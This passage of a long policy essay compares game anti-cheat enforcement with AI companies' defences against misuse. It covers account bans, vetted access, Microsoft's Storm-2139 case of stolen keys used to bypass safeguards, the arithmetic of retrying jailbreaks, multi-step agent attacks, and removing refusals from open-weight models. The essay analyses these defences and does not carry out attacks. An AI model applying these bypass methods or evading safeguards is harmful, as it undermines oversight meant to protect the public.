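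Nobody outside the companies knows the value of *b*. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 flagged 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity examples and 94.8% of the biology ones in a deliberately difficult test. But a flag can lead to a closer review or a restriction instead of a ban, so the chance of losing an account on any one attempt is probably much lower.

The formula also treats every account as separate. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts too and try to stop the same person from opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, which reposts an OpenAI statement. If one ban can close all six accounts, the attacker needs a different phone number, payment card and internet connection for each, which raises the price.

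Attackers are trying to keep the cost of access down. Google Cloud reports that they use automated registration to get anonymous access to premium models, and cover part of the cost by abusing free trials and cycling through accounts. Others steal access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took AI access keys from companies they had broken into, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key costs them little extra, and a ban would have hit the company they stole it from.

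### Visible refusals and hidden ones

A visible refusal works like a small-scale instant ban, because the attacker learns within seconds that a prompt has failed, changes it and tries again. More detailed feedback makes this easier, as OpenAI found with outside testers who could see which safeguards had blocked them.

Fast feedback may be more useful to attackers now that AI can rework whatever gets detected. Anthropic's report describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it until it went undetected. The example involves malware rather than a jailbreak, but an attacker with such a system loses very little time when it can see that it has been detected.

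A company could instead secretly switch a suspected attacker to a weaker model, or have the model give plausible but useless answers. The second option would be the closest equivalent to Damage Shield. Either approach would work poorly in cybersecurity, where an attacker can run the code and see that it fails. It might work better in biology, where checking an answer could take weeks in a laboratory.

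But a hidden response would do serious damage when the company suspects the wrong person. A *Call of Duty* player loses a match if Activision wrongly weakens them, while a doctor or a security engineer might act on a false answer. People couldn't appeal, because they wouldn't know anything had happened. Once a company admitted to giving some users false answers, everyone else would have reason to doubt theirs.

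OpenAI mostly tells users when it limits their access or sends a request to a fallback model, and it lists the messages they may see. It may also tell developers, through an error message, that its cybersecurity policy blocked a request. These messages help attackers too, as does Anthropic's notice about Fable 5's fallback, but that seems a fair tradeoff for not deceiving everyone else.

A reasonable middle course is for a company to refuse openly, keep quiet about which signals made it suspect the account, and act on the account later. The attacker learns that a prompt failed but not which attempts counted against the account. This doesn't require the model to give deliberately false answers, and a banned user can still appeal.

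An AI company can't safely wait as long as Valve did. In the example with six accounts, suppose the company lets each detected account make 50 more attempts before closing it. The chance that an account eventually succeeds rises from one in six to about one in two, so the attacker needs only about two accounts. A delay is much safer if the company meanwhile makes each attempt less likely to succeed.

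### Stricter rules for suspicious accounts

OpenAI's stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts do something like this. When these are on, GPT-6 Astra refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it normally allows. The account stays open, so OpenAI can keep monitoring it while deciding whether to issue a ban. In the meantime, the refusals make each attempt less likely to succeed, which lowers *q* in the arithmetic above without requiring fake answers.

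OpenAI has to look beyond single messages to decide which accounts are suspicious. Programmers find individual software flaws in their ordinary work, but a user who keeps trying to combine flaws into a larger attack across many conversations looks more suspicious. For Astra, OpenAI gave its monitoring of high-risk users more context to help spot such patterns.

An attacker can respond by splitting the work between accounts, so that no single account shows the whole pattern. Cheap accounts therefore let attackers avoid suspicion as well as replace banned accounts.

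Instead of banning an account, OpenAI can cut off its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or prompt the user to apply for a vetted program. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI punish one abusive user without cutting off the whole business.

Like Valve's trust score, this system can act on suspicion without proof. That is easier to justify than a ban because an honest user loses less. But security researchers are more likely than most people to get a bad rating because their normal work looks like an attack. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and admits that it may catch valuable defensive work.

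### Vetted access

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" reads the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it. The program it announced therefore vets the person making the request.

OpenAI started the program in February 2026 and later expanded it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. It now runs under the name Daybreak and has two levels above ordinary access, as OpenAI describes:

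| Level | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user with access to the model | Normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to specialised cybersecurity models |

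Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. The identity check involves a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers.

These rules raise the price of an account. A banned attacker can buy another phone number for cents, but can't easily get another legal identity. The security key stops a thief who has only a member's password from using the account. The ban on resale is meant to stop one approved member from supplying many unapproved users, but OpenAI can enforce it only if it notices the resale.

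Approved accounts are also more valuable to attackers. In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue raised the share of simulated attack exercises that Astra completed from 7.4% to 76.9%. But by late 2026, approved Blue members who used Astra still got the standard safeguards, and only Red members got fewer refusals. Some limits remain even after approval. With Daybreak Blue on in the tests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cybersecurity requests.

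Identity checks don't reveal what someone intends to do. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's threat report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. A record of paid security work would normally count in an applicant's favor. Vetting still gives the AI company a name to connect to any later abuse, which deters people within reach of the police much more than it deters a foreign intelligence service.

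### Wrongful bans and people without papers

Even a very accurate detector can ban more honest people than attackers when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million honest accounts and 5,000 malicious ones, and its detector catches 80% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in 10,000. It will flag 4,000 attackers and 10,000 honest users, so 71% of the flagged accounts will be honest. Automatic bans on that evidence would be indefensible. A second review that clears 99% of the honest users would leave only about 100 of them flagged, which is why OpenAI's extra stages of review are worth the delay.

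Games have also banned innocent players, even with far simpler evidence. In October 2023, AMD added a graphics software feature that changed *Counter-Strike 2*'s code to reduce delay. Valve's anti-cheat flagged the change as tampering and banned players who had switched the feature on. Valve promised to reverse the bans once AMD had fixed the software. It could do so because the cause was known and the bans were visible. A player with an unexplained low trust score has a much weaker case.

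Other players can also make false accusations. Activision saw a rise in malicious reports in 2023 and began to penalise people who filed them. It says that reports can't trigger a mitigation without other evidence, however many there are. An AI company mostly avoids this problem, because it can examine the conversation itself and its users have no opponents who might report them out of resentment at losing.

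Identity checks shut out some people who have done nothing wrong. When Blizzard launched *Overwatch 2* in October 2022, it required a phone number from every player and rejected many prepaid numbers. After complaints, it dropped the requirement for most existing players. Daybreak requires much more. It isn't available in every region, and a capable 17-year-old or someone without an accepted document can't join. If verification fails, OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it.

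Approved members can also lose access. OpenAI removed some Daybreak Blue members because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules, but didn't guarantee approval. Because of the account security, a member who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may never get the account back.

Identity checks also reduce privacy. Many good security researchers work under pseudonyms, but an individual Daybreak member has to give up that anonymity, at least to OpenAI, by linking a legal name to an account full of questions about breaking into computers. This is a minor nuisance for an employee of a large security company, but a researcher in a country that prosecutes people for reporting flaws could have good reason not to apply.

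## Lawsuits, arrests and pressure on sellers

Bans remove customers one at a time, and the seller can usually find more. Closing the seller's business would take the cheat away from all its customers at once, including those the game company never detected. Collins and colleagues point out that if cheats were clearly illegal, prosecuting sellers might be the best defence, and strong anti-cheat would matter less. But only a few countries, mainly South Korea and China, have laws specifically against cheat software, so game companies elsewhere have to sue.

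### Blizzard against Glider and Bossland

Blizzard's two main claims against MDY Industries, maker of the *World of Warcraft* bot Glider, were ordinary copyright infringement and violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This US law prohibits selling tools designed mainly to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

Blizzard won first on copyright, when a court found in July 2008 that distributing Glider infringed the company's copyrights. MDY then had to pay $6 million, according to The Register's *Blizzard awarded $6m in WoW bot case* (2008). That was about $50 for each license sold, and well above the $3.5 million MDY had earned. MDY shut Glider down in March 2009, after the US District Court for the District of Arizona issued its *Order and Permanent Injunction*. Engadget's *Glider down for the count* (2009) reassured Glider customers that MDY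 did not have to give Blizzard its sales records.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the injunction in place. It held that using a bot broke the player's contract with Blizzard (Internet and Technology Law's *Blizzard Beats Bot*) but did not infringe copyright. The DMCA claim succeeded because MDY had redesigned Glider to get past Warden, whose check at login controlled access to the live game world (Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Says DMCA Anticircumvention Provision Gives New Access Prevention Right* (2011)). Warden did not control access to the game files already on the player's disk, and the ruling didn't cover those.

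The lawsuit against Glider's seller succeeded under anti-circumvention law, although Collins and colleagues say they found no successful case of this kind against a cheat seller. According to McCurley in *The Lawbringer*, the lawsuit seems to have ended in a settlement, and Glider never came back.

Sellers may still have a defence. The DMCA lets people get around a technical measure when this is necessary to make an independent program work with another one. Velzen and Lee note in *Legal hacks to eliminate cheating in games* that MDY couldn't use this defence for procedural reasons, so it is untested in a cheat case. Being undetectable is a selling point for cheats, but they think anyone who advertises it would find the defence hard to use.

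*World of Warcraft* still had bots after Glider closed. Two shareholders founded the German company Bossland in 2009, as KitGuru reports, and its bot Honorbuddy became Blizzard's next big target. In January 2017, Germany's Federal Supreme Court banned Bossland from selling its *World of Warcraft* bots (Beckendorf (2017), in *Supreme Court rules on illegal sale of bot software*). In March, Bossland admitted in the English High Court that selling its bots to British residents infringed Blizzard's rights. A US court then awarded Blizzard $8,563,600, or $200 for each of 42,818 violations, because Bossland had not defended itself there (TorrentFreak's *Blizzard Beats Cheat Maker, Wins $8.5 Million Copyright Damages* (2017)). Bossland's website stayed up, and the company still claimed there that "botting is not against any law", according to PC Gamer's *Overwatch cheat maker ordered to pay $8.6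 million in damages to Blizzard*.

The US judgment probably wasn't the main reason Bossland later shut down, although Collins and colleagues cite the shutdown as evidence that legal action worked. Bossland gave up Honorbuddy a few days after a major ban wave, which hit every *World of Warcraft* account linked to a detected user's Battle.net account (Mein-MMO's *German WoW bot Honorbuddy gives up after ban wave*). PCGamesN reports that Bossland blamed both the six-year legal dispute and Blizzard's new scanning. The US damages reportedly weren't enforceable in Germany. Bossland kept a few bots for other companies' games, but in a later newsletter quoted by Mein-MMO, it lamented that most of its community had left along with the Blizzard bots.

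### Bungie's four-year campaign

Bungie sued several sellers of *Destiny 2* cheats. One of them, Elite Boss Tech, settled for $13.5 million in June 2022. The operators of Lavi Cheats and Veteran Cheats never responded, so Bungie won default judgments against them.

The damages were far larger than the sellers' earnings. Lavi Cheats owed $6.7 million, of which $5.58 million was for breaking the DMCA (PC Gamer's *Destiny 2 cheat maker refuses to show up for court*). Veteran Cheats owed $12,059,912.98, according to Destructoid. Most of that was $2,000 for each of its 5,848 downloads, and the total was 82 times the $147,000 it had earned from them. The threat to a seller depends on how much of this the winner can collect:

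*expected penalty = judgment × share the winner collects*

Bungie would have to collect only 1.2% of the Veteran Cheats judgment to wipe out that revenue. But Bungie may collect nothing if the seller is abroad and has no assets within the court's reach. PCGamesN doubted that Bungie would ever receive the money.

After the judgment, Lavi Cheats still averaged 153,000 visits a month from August to October 2023, making it the fifth busiest of the 21 sites that Collins and colleagues examined closely. They found that every site Bungie had sued was still in business, but only one, ring-1, still sold a *Destiny 2* cheat. This was a success for Bungie, but it meant that other game companies faced experienced sellers who had one fewer game to work on.

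AimJunkies did defend itself against Bungie. An arbitrator held its parent company, Phoenix Digital, responsible for a developer's "malicious" circumvention of Bungie's protections (Esports Legal News, *AimJunkies aims at Bungie and files an appeal*, 2023) and awarded Bungie almost $4.4 million in damages and fees. In May 2024, a jury also found AimJunkies liable for copyright infringement, the first such verdict against a cheat maker, but awarded only the $63,210 that AimJunkies had made in profit. After losing its challenge to the arbitration award, AimJunkies still advertised cheats for more than 100 other games (Insider Gaming).

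AimJunkies dropped its last appeal in 2025, and its website was offline by then, according to TorrentFreak's *Bungie's Copyright Battle Against Cheat Seller AimJunkies Ends with Final Capitulation*. TorrentFreak also received an email in AimJunkies' name that admitted everything and apologised, but couldn't confirm who sent it. So one of the sites that Collins and colleagues had found still trading closed about four years after Bungie sued.

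### Activision's judgment and its letters

EngineOwning was the busiest cheat site in the Collins study. In May 2024, a US court ordered it to pay Activision $14,465,000 in damages, stop making cheats and hand over its main web address (PC Gamer's *Activision wins $14.5 million in lawsuit against Call of Duty cheat maker*). The damages were more than four years of the site's revenue, even at the top of the study's estimate. But no defendant had appeared in the case since July 2023, and the business had apparently moved from Germany to Dubai. EngineOwning said a new owner had taken over years earlier, gave customers a list of backup addresses and promised "business as usual" for years to come.

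EngineOwning had stopped selling cheats for *Modern Warfare 3* and *Warzone* at the time. It said this was because Activision's anti-cheat could detect them, and that it would resume sales once it had fixed the problem.

| Seller | Legal result | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Glider | $6 million order and injunction | Closed in 2009 |
| Bossland | Sales bans in Germany and the US, $8.6 million in US damages | Dropped its Blizzard bots after a ban wave |
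| Veteran Cheats | $12.1 million by default | Dropped *Destiny 2*, kept selling other cheats |
| Lavi Cheats | $6.7 million by default | Dropped *Destiny 2*, kept selling other cheats |
| AimJunkies | $63,210 verdict and about $4.4 million in arbitration | Dropped *Destiny 2*; website offline by the end of the case |
| EngineOwning | $14.5 million by default and loss of its address | Announced backup addresses and vowed to continue |

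The three sellers that closed or gave up their main products had all fought Blizzard or Bungie in court, while the three that kept going had lost by default. Six cases don't prove much, but an obvious explanation is that sellers who hire lawyers usually have a business or property that a court can reach, and they also have to pay the lawyers. Sellers who can safely ignore a lawsuit can probably ignore the resulting judgment too.

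Activision now relies heavily on cease-and-desist letters, which demand that a seller stop or face a lawsuit and are much cheaper than a trial. In March 2025, SoloQ Services closed after receiving one, although some players claimed that closed sellers were returning under new names (Windows Central's *5 more Call of Duty cheat providers have been shuttered by Activision* (2025)). Four more sellers dropped cheats for Activision's games that month. At least one, ZZ'S, kept selling cheats for other games, according to Hitmarker's *Activision continues to tackle Call of Duty cheat providers*.

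In August 2026, Activision posted a video of its representative delivering a letter to the cheat seller Elocarry at home in Ohio. Elocarry paused sales of *Call of Duty* cheats. By Activision's count, it had by then sent more than 80 letters, shut down more than 30 vendors and disrupted more than 375 reseller operations (TechSpot, 2026).

The reseller total had grown quickly from the "over 150" in Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025). The number of closed cheat makers had grown much less, from the more than 25 that Activision claimed in May 2025. The two announcements may count sellers differently, but if the figures are comparable, Activision was mostly disrupting shops, which are easier to replace than the people who write the cheats. Activision also counts a reseller as disrupted when its software merely stops working.

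Some cheat developers allegedly ignore the letters. In March 2025, Activision sent another letter to the alleged maker of the Zenith cheat, who announced online that he was no longer providing services for its games. Activision later sued, alleging that he had not stopped. The websites named in its complaint seemed inactive, but Aftermath found a version of Zenith on other cheat sites at $50 for three months.

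### Arrests in South Korea and China

Cheat sellers can ignore a foreign judgment more easily than a prison sentence. In late 2016, South Korea passed a law against making and distributing cheats, punishable by up to five years in prison or a fine of about $43,000 (PC Gamer's *Arrested Overwatch hacker in South Korea fined $10,000*). Police in Seoul then spent a year investigating *Overwatch* cheats with Blizzard's help and arrested 13 people, according to Kotaku's *Korean Overwatch Hackers Arrested*. One of the first two sentences was two years of probation, and the other was a fine of 10 million won, about $9,300.

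TheGamer's *Overwatch Hacker Sentenced To Prison In South Korea* describes a bigger seller, who earned about $180,000. The court gave him a suspended one-year prison sentence. Even the maximum fine would have been less than a quarter of his earnings, so a fine would not deter someone like him unless the state also confiscated those earnings.

Chinese police have pursued much larger businesses. In 2018, they arrested 15 people over cheats for *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds* (*PUBG*), after about 120 arrests earlier that year (TechPowerUp's *Chinese Police Busts PUBG Cheat Selling Gang*). In the best-known case, in 2021, police in Kunshan worked with the game company Tencent against a group nicknamed "Chicken Drumstick", which had taken in about $76 million from subscriptions. They arrested ten people, destroyed 17 cheats and seized assets worth $46 million, including luxury cars (GamesIndustry.biz's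 *Tencent helps bust "world's biggest" cheating operation*). Those assets were worth about 60% of the group's revenue.

In June 2023, in what was evidently the same case, a Kunshan court sentenced two people to four years in prison over the "Chicken Leg" cheats for *PUBG Mobile* and a related game. China IP Law Update's *Kunshan Court Sentences Defendants to 4-Year Prison Term for Selling Game Cheat* identifies them as the people who handled sales and money. They had worked with overseas teams that ran the operation. Imprisoning them closed an important sales channel, but the sentences did not cover the overseas teams.

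The best available data on whether any of this reduced cheating comes from Tencent and appears in iResearch's *射击类游戏外挂作弊人群洞察白皮书* (2026), a Chinese market research report produced jointly with *Valorant*. Tencent dealt with 25,225 different PC cheats in 2020 and 23,761 in 2021, the year of the Kunshan arrests. The number had risen to 61,668 by 2024 and was 61,465 in the first half of 2025 alone.

This is a poor measure of what the arrests achieved, because the Kunshan group sold cheats for mobile games and the series covers PC games. Popular new shooters also attracted more cheat developers, and sellers increasingly make a separate version for each customer, which inflates the count. Still, prosecutions did not stop the overall supply from growing. Police broke up more groups every year from 2023 to 2025, and each case involved between 3 million and 30 million yuan (roughly $400,000 to $4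 million).

Demand survived too. iResearch surveyed 1,200 people who had recently used cheats in shooters. They had spent an average of 1,252 yuan in six months, or about $30 a month, and only 8.5% said the prospect of a ten-year ban would make them stop. Cheats also apparently remain cheap in China despite the risk of prison for sellers. One interviewee had bought aimbots and wallhacks on a second-hand marketplace for between 10 and 30 yuan, or less than $5.

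### Payments, web addresses and trust

A seller the police can't reach still needs a way to get paid. Payment companies have records that can help game companies, such as the Stripe data that Bungie used against Veteran Cheats, and they can also close the seller's account.

Losing card payments raises a seller's break-even price if some customers won't use cryptocurrency. The invented seller from earlier has 300 customers and a cheat that lasts 60 days and costs $13,000 to develop and run over that time, so the break-even price is $0.72 per customer per day. If a third of the customers leave because they can no longer pay by card, it rises to $1.08. The increase lasts as long as payment companies keep the seller out, even if the cheat gets no harder to make. But many cheat sites already accept cryptocurrency, and the Kunshan sellers took Bitcoin.

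Courts can also pressure the services that bring in customers. The injunction against Veteran Cheats barred it from using domain name services, YouTube, Discord, Reddit and other platforms to sell or promote cheats for Bungie's games. A seller can register another web address within minutes, but regular customers have to find it and trust that it isn't a scammer's copy.

That trust may be worth attacking directly. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) tested ways to damage sellers' reputations in illicit markets, where buyers can't easily judge quality in advance. Tampering with ratings alone had no effect, but interfering with deliveries cut the market's efficiency by 70%, and doing both cut it by 76%. However, the dominant seller gained market share over time when deliveries were unreliable.

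If game cheats follow the same pattern, posting fake bad reviews would be a waste of time, but breaking cheats that people have already paid for would hurt sellers badly. Activision did something close to this in 2025. When a cheat provider returned after weeks offline, Activision quickly detected its cheat, banned many of its customers and forced the provider offline again, giving customers good reason to hesitate before resubscribing.

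In iResearch's Chinese survey, 40% of respondents said someone had scammed them when they tried to buy a cheat, whereas Collins and colleagues found no evidence of scams on popular Western sites. Criminal enforcement may partly explain the difference, since a seller who has to keep moving can't build up years of reviews, but the two studies used very different methods.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

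AI companies can use the same legal tools against people who sell access to a model with its safeguards bypassed. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused the group, which it calls Storm-2139, of using stolen customer keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing the safeguards with custom software, and reselling the access with instructions for making harmful images. Buyers used the access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

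The group had a supply chain much like that of a cheat business. Microsoft describes three roles: creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and the seizure disrupted the service and provided evidence about the people behind it. Members began guessing in their chat channels who Microsoft would name, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others.

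In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States and was preparing to refer cases to law enforcement. A US judgment will have much less effect on the defendant in Iran than on the one in Britain, just as Activision's had little effect on EngineOwning in Dubai. Seizing the website and cancelling the stolen keys worked against all of them immediately.

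The stolen keys also made this an easier case than a typical jailbreak. Breaking into someone else's account is an established computer crime, whether or not the intruder then bypasses a safeguard. If a seller had opened accounts honestly and sold only a jailbreak prompt, Microsoft would have had to rely much more on its terms of service and on anti-circumvention law. Judging by Glider, an anti-circumvention claim could work if a court accepts that a safety classifier controls access to a copyrighted work. But Warden kept detected bots out of the game world, while a classifier lets the user in and blocks only certain answers.

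A prompt posted for free is even harder to stop through legal action. There may be no payments to trace, customer list to obtain, shop to seize or profits to recover. If the author takes the prompt down, other people can repost it. A court might also treat text explaining how a model fails as protected speech, especially if the author gains nothing from its misuse. The AI company is usually better off fixing the model than looking for the author.

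### Protecting researchers who report bypasses

Laws broad enough to cover every jailbreaker would also cover people who look for jailbreaks to report them. AI companies' terms generally forbid users to bypass safeguards, so an independent researcher who does it could lose their account and, at least in theory, be sued. Bug bounties give permission, but the company decides who may take part and which problems count, so a researcher may not get permission to test something that would embarrass the company.

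In March 2024, hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. Protecting accounts matters because a ban can end a study even without a lawsuit. Supporters proposed that independent reviewers, such as universities, could vouch for researchers so that a company couldn't shut out its critics.

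US authorities have provided only some of this protection. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer crime law. The Copyright Office also has a DMCA exemption for security research. In 2024, it declined to recommend a separate exemption for research into AI bias and similar problems, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from the DMCA.

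The companies seriously worry that any attacker can claim to be a researcher once caught. If a company had to wait for proof of bad intent, the attacker would get more attempts. They also worry that even a well-meaning researcher might publish a flaw before it is repaired.

Conditions on researchers can address most of this. They could be required to register before testing, use only their own accounts, stop once the problem is clear and report it privately, with a fixed date after which they may publish. The company could still block dangerous answers during the research and suspend an account in an emergency, provided someone independent reviewed the decision quickly. These conditions would not protect a seller like Storm-2139, which used other people's keys and never reported anything.

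Registration would discourage pseudonymous researchers, just as Daybreak's identity checks do. A promise from one company wouldn't bind a prosecutor, or a rival company whose model is vulnerable to the same prompt.

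## Where jailbreaks differ from cheats

Storm-2139 had developers, resellers and regular customers, so Microsoft could pursue it much as Activision pursues a cheat shop. Many people who misuse AI models don't belong to a network like this. Some need a jailbreak only once, to get a single answer. Others run an open-weight model on their own computers, where its developer can't see them. The history of game anti-cheat is a poorer guide to these people, who are mostly harder to stop than cheaters.

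### One answer or every evening

A cheater wants an aimbot to work tonight, tomorrow and at the weekend. Nobody would pay for one that worked in one match out of 100. But a jailbreak that works once in 100 attempts may be good enough for someone who wants a single dangerous answer, because they can keep trying:

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* is the number of attempts. If *p* is 1%, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The attacker therefore has about a 95% chance of getting the answer. Cutting *p* to 0.1% sounds like a huge improvement, but the attacker can get back to 95% with about 3,000 attempts, which a program can make.

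This calculation overstates the attacker's chance of success if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose half of all dangerous questions get through 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of success after 300 attempts is only about 50%, because repetition doesn't help with the second half. Bans also limit the number of attempts, at least when new accounts are expensive.

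The attacker also has to recognise a good answer. A cheater sees at once whether an aimbot works, but a novice who gets an answer about biology may not know whether it is right. Retrying therefore helps experts more than novices. Even so, attackers need only one success, which is a big advantage that cheaters don't have.

### Ten steps in a row

An attacker who needs help with a long task has worse odds. Suppose a project has ten steps and each has a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. Without retries, the chance of completing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A safeguard that misses half of what it should catch would therefore still stop nearly everyone who had to get past it ten times.

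Retries quickly undo this:

| Tries allowed at each step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 75% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 52% |

An attacker with unlimited retries finishes after 20 tries on average. A long chain therefore protects people only if the attacker loses something with each failure, such as an account or a week of work.

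The steps may not be independent either. A universal jailbreak that works on the first step will probably work on the other nine, so the chance of completing all ten could be closer to one in two than one in a thousand. Anthropic says it counts breadth in its severity scale partly because a broader technique is more likely to cover every step when harm takes several. OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's safeguards assuming that an attacker might complete a step, so it put barriers along the whole chain.

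### Why agents are more like cheats

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and reading the results, make such chains common. AISI tests them on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the attack on this network as 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A jailbreak for a task like this has to keep working until the end.

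Every message gives the safeguards another chance to stop the agent, so the same numbers as for the single question now favor the defender. If each of 300 messages has an independent 1% chance of triggering a block that ends the task, only about 5% of attempts will reach the end.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures safeguards in a way rather like measuring a cheat's uptime. It counts how many messages, up to 300, a model completes on an exploit development task before it refuses or is blocked. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did not refuse on any of the ten tasks.

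Someone who misuses an agent therefore needs, like a cheater, a bypass that works for hours and works again the next day. Fast patching and account monitoring can both interrupt them, whereas someone with one question may have left before either takes effect. But an attacker might save the agent's progress and continue from another account, while a cheater can't resume a match after a ban.

### Seeing everything except the purpose

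The provider of a hosted model owns the machine and sees every request, so it doesn't need a kernel driver to find out what its users are doing. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can also search its 30 days of stored Fable 5 queries to see whether anyone has already used it. A game company can't check what was in the memory of a player's computer last week unless its anti-cheat saved it.

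Companies do find misuse this way. Anthropic disrupted operations in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, scams and influence operations. In one case, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), a user wanted help with a grant application for research that would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to affect how well it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request.

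The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the scientists it stopped had good or bad intentions. It blocked them because missing a real attacker could have severe consequences. An honest virologist may ask exactly the same question as a dishonest one. Valve had much better evidence against its 40,000 *Dota 2* cheaters, since honest players never read the hidden data.

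An AI company sees far more than a game company does, but it often has more trouble telling whether what it sees is harmful. Overall, the defender still has the advantage because it can block a doubtful request before it causes harm, though this means blocking some honest scientists too.

Only one of the reported cases, a campaign to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's newest models. That might mean the stronger safeguards on Fable 5 work, but the model was available for only about two of the nine months, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had found.

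### When the user owns the model

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up all these advantages and puts the user in the cheater's position. The user is even better off in one way, because they can choose where to run the model, whereas a cheater still has to connect to the game company's server, which can withhold information or ban the account.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these models' safeguards survive deliberate modification. It tried nine kinds of modification on each of 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, searching for the most effective settings. It then scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. A modification counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies with everything but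 has lost its abilities isn't much use to an attacker.

Each of the 21 models rose above 0.74 under at least one modification, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best hold for only several hundred. Cheat sellers' status pages have a similar weakness, because the makers of the cheats report how well their own products work.

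The models in this comparison were much smaller than the best open-weight models of 2026. Those larger models have weak safeguards even without modification. AISI found that the safeguards hardly hindered its cybersecurity tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a request, but complied after the testers repeated it a few times. GLM-5.2 did somewhat better in CAISI's tests, refusing most openly malicious cybersecurity requests even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But these refusals make little difference once users host the model themselves and remove them.

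People who want a model without refusals don't have to remove them themselves. At the end of August 2026, a startup released a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, less than a month after the original came out, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The startup says the model keeps its reasoning and programming abilities. The model still won't produce some content, such as sexual material involving children. It is meant for jobs like offensive security testing, and the company seems to be targeting developers fed up with the caution of models like Fable 5.

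A modified copy of GLM-5.3 will work for as long as the customer has a machine to run it on, whereas a cheat seller has to keep paying for repairs.

### How far behind open models are

The main protection against open-weight models is that they are less capable than the best hosted ones. Researchers usually express this gap as the delay between the release of a hosted model and the release of an open model that matches it. The research group Epoch AI tracks this delay in *Open-weight models*, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests.

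| Source | What it compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cybersecurity, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, two leading open models of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Overall ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
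| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. For example, Z.ai placed the programming ability of its model GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on its own unpublished programming test.

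A delay of a few months can also hide a large difference in ability when hosted models improve suddenly, as they did in cybersecurity in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the leading US models with Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026 whose developer planned to publish its weights. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best hosted models completed it in six and seven.

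Kimi K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, where models try to build exploits for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best US models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so the comparison is close to an attacker's choice between an open model and a thoroughly jailbroken hosted one.

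If the delay of six to seven months holds, an open-weight model as good at cybersecurity as GPT-6 Astra would appear around March or April 2027. But the delay might not hold. AISI warned in July that its results didn't show whether open models would match the jump that had occurred in April.

### The price of the substitute

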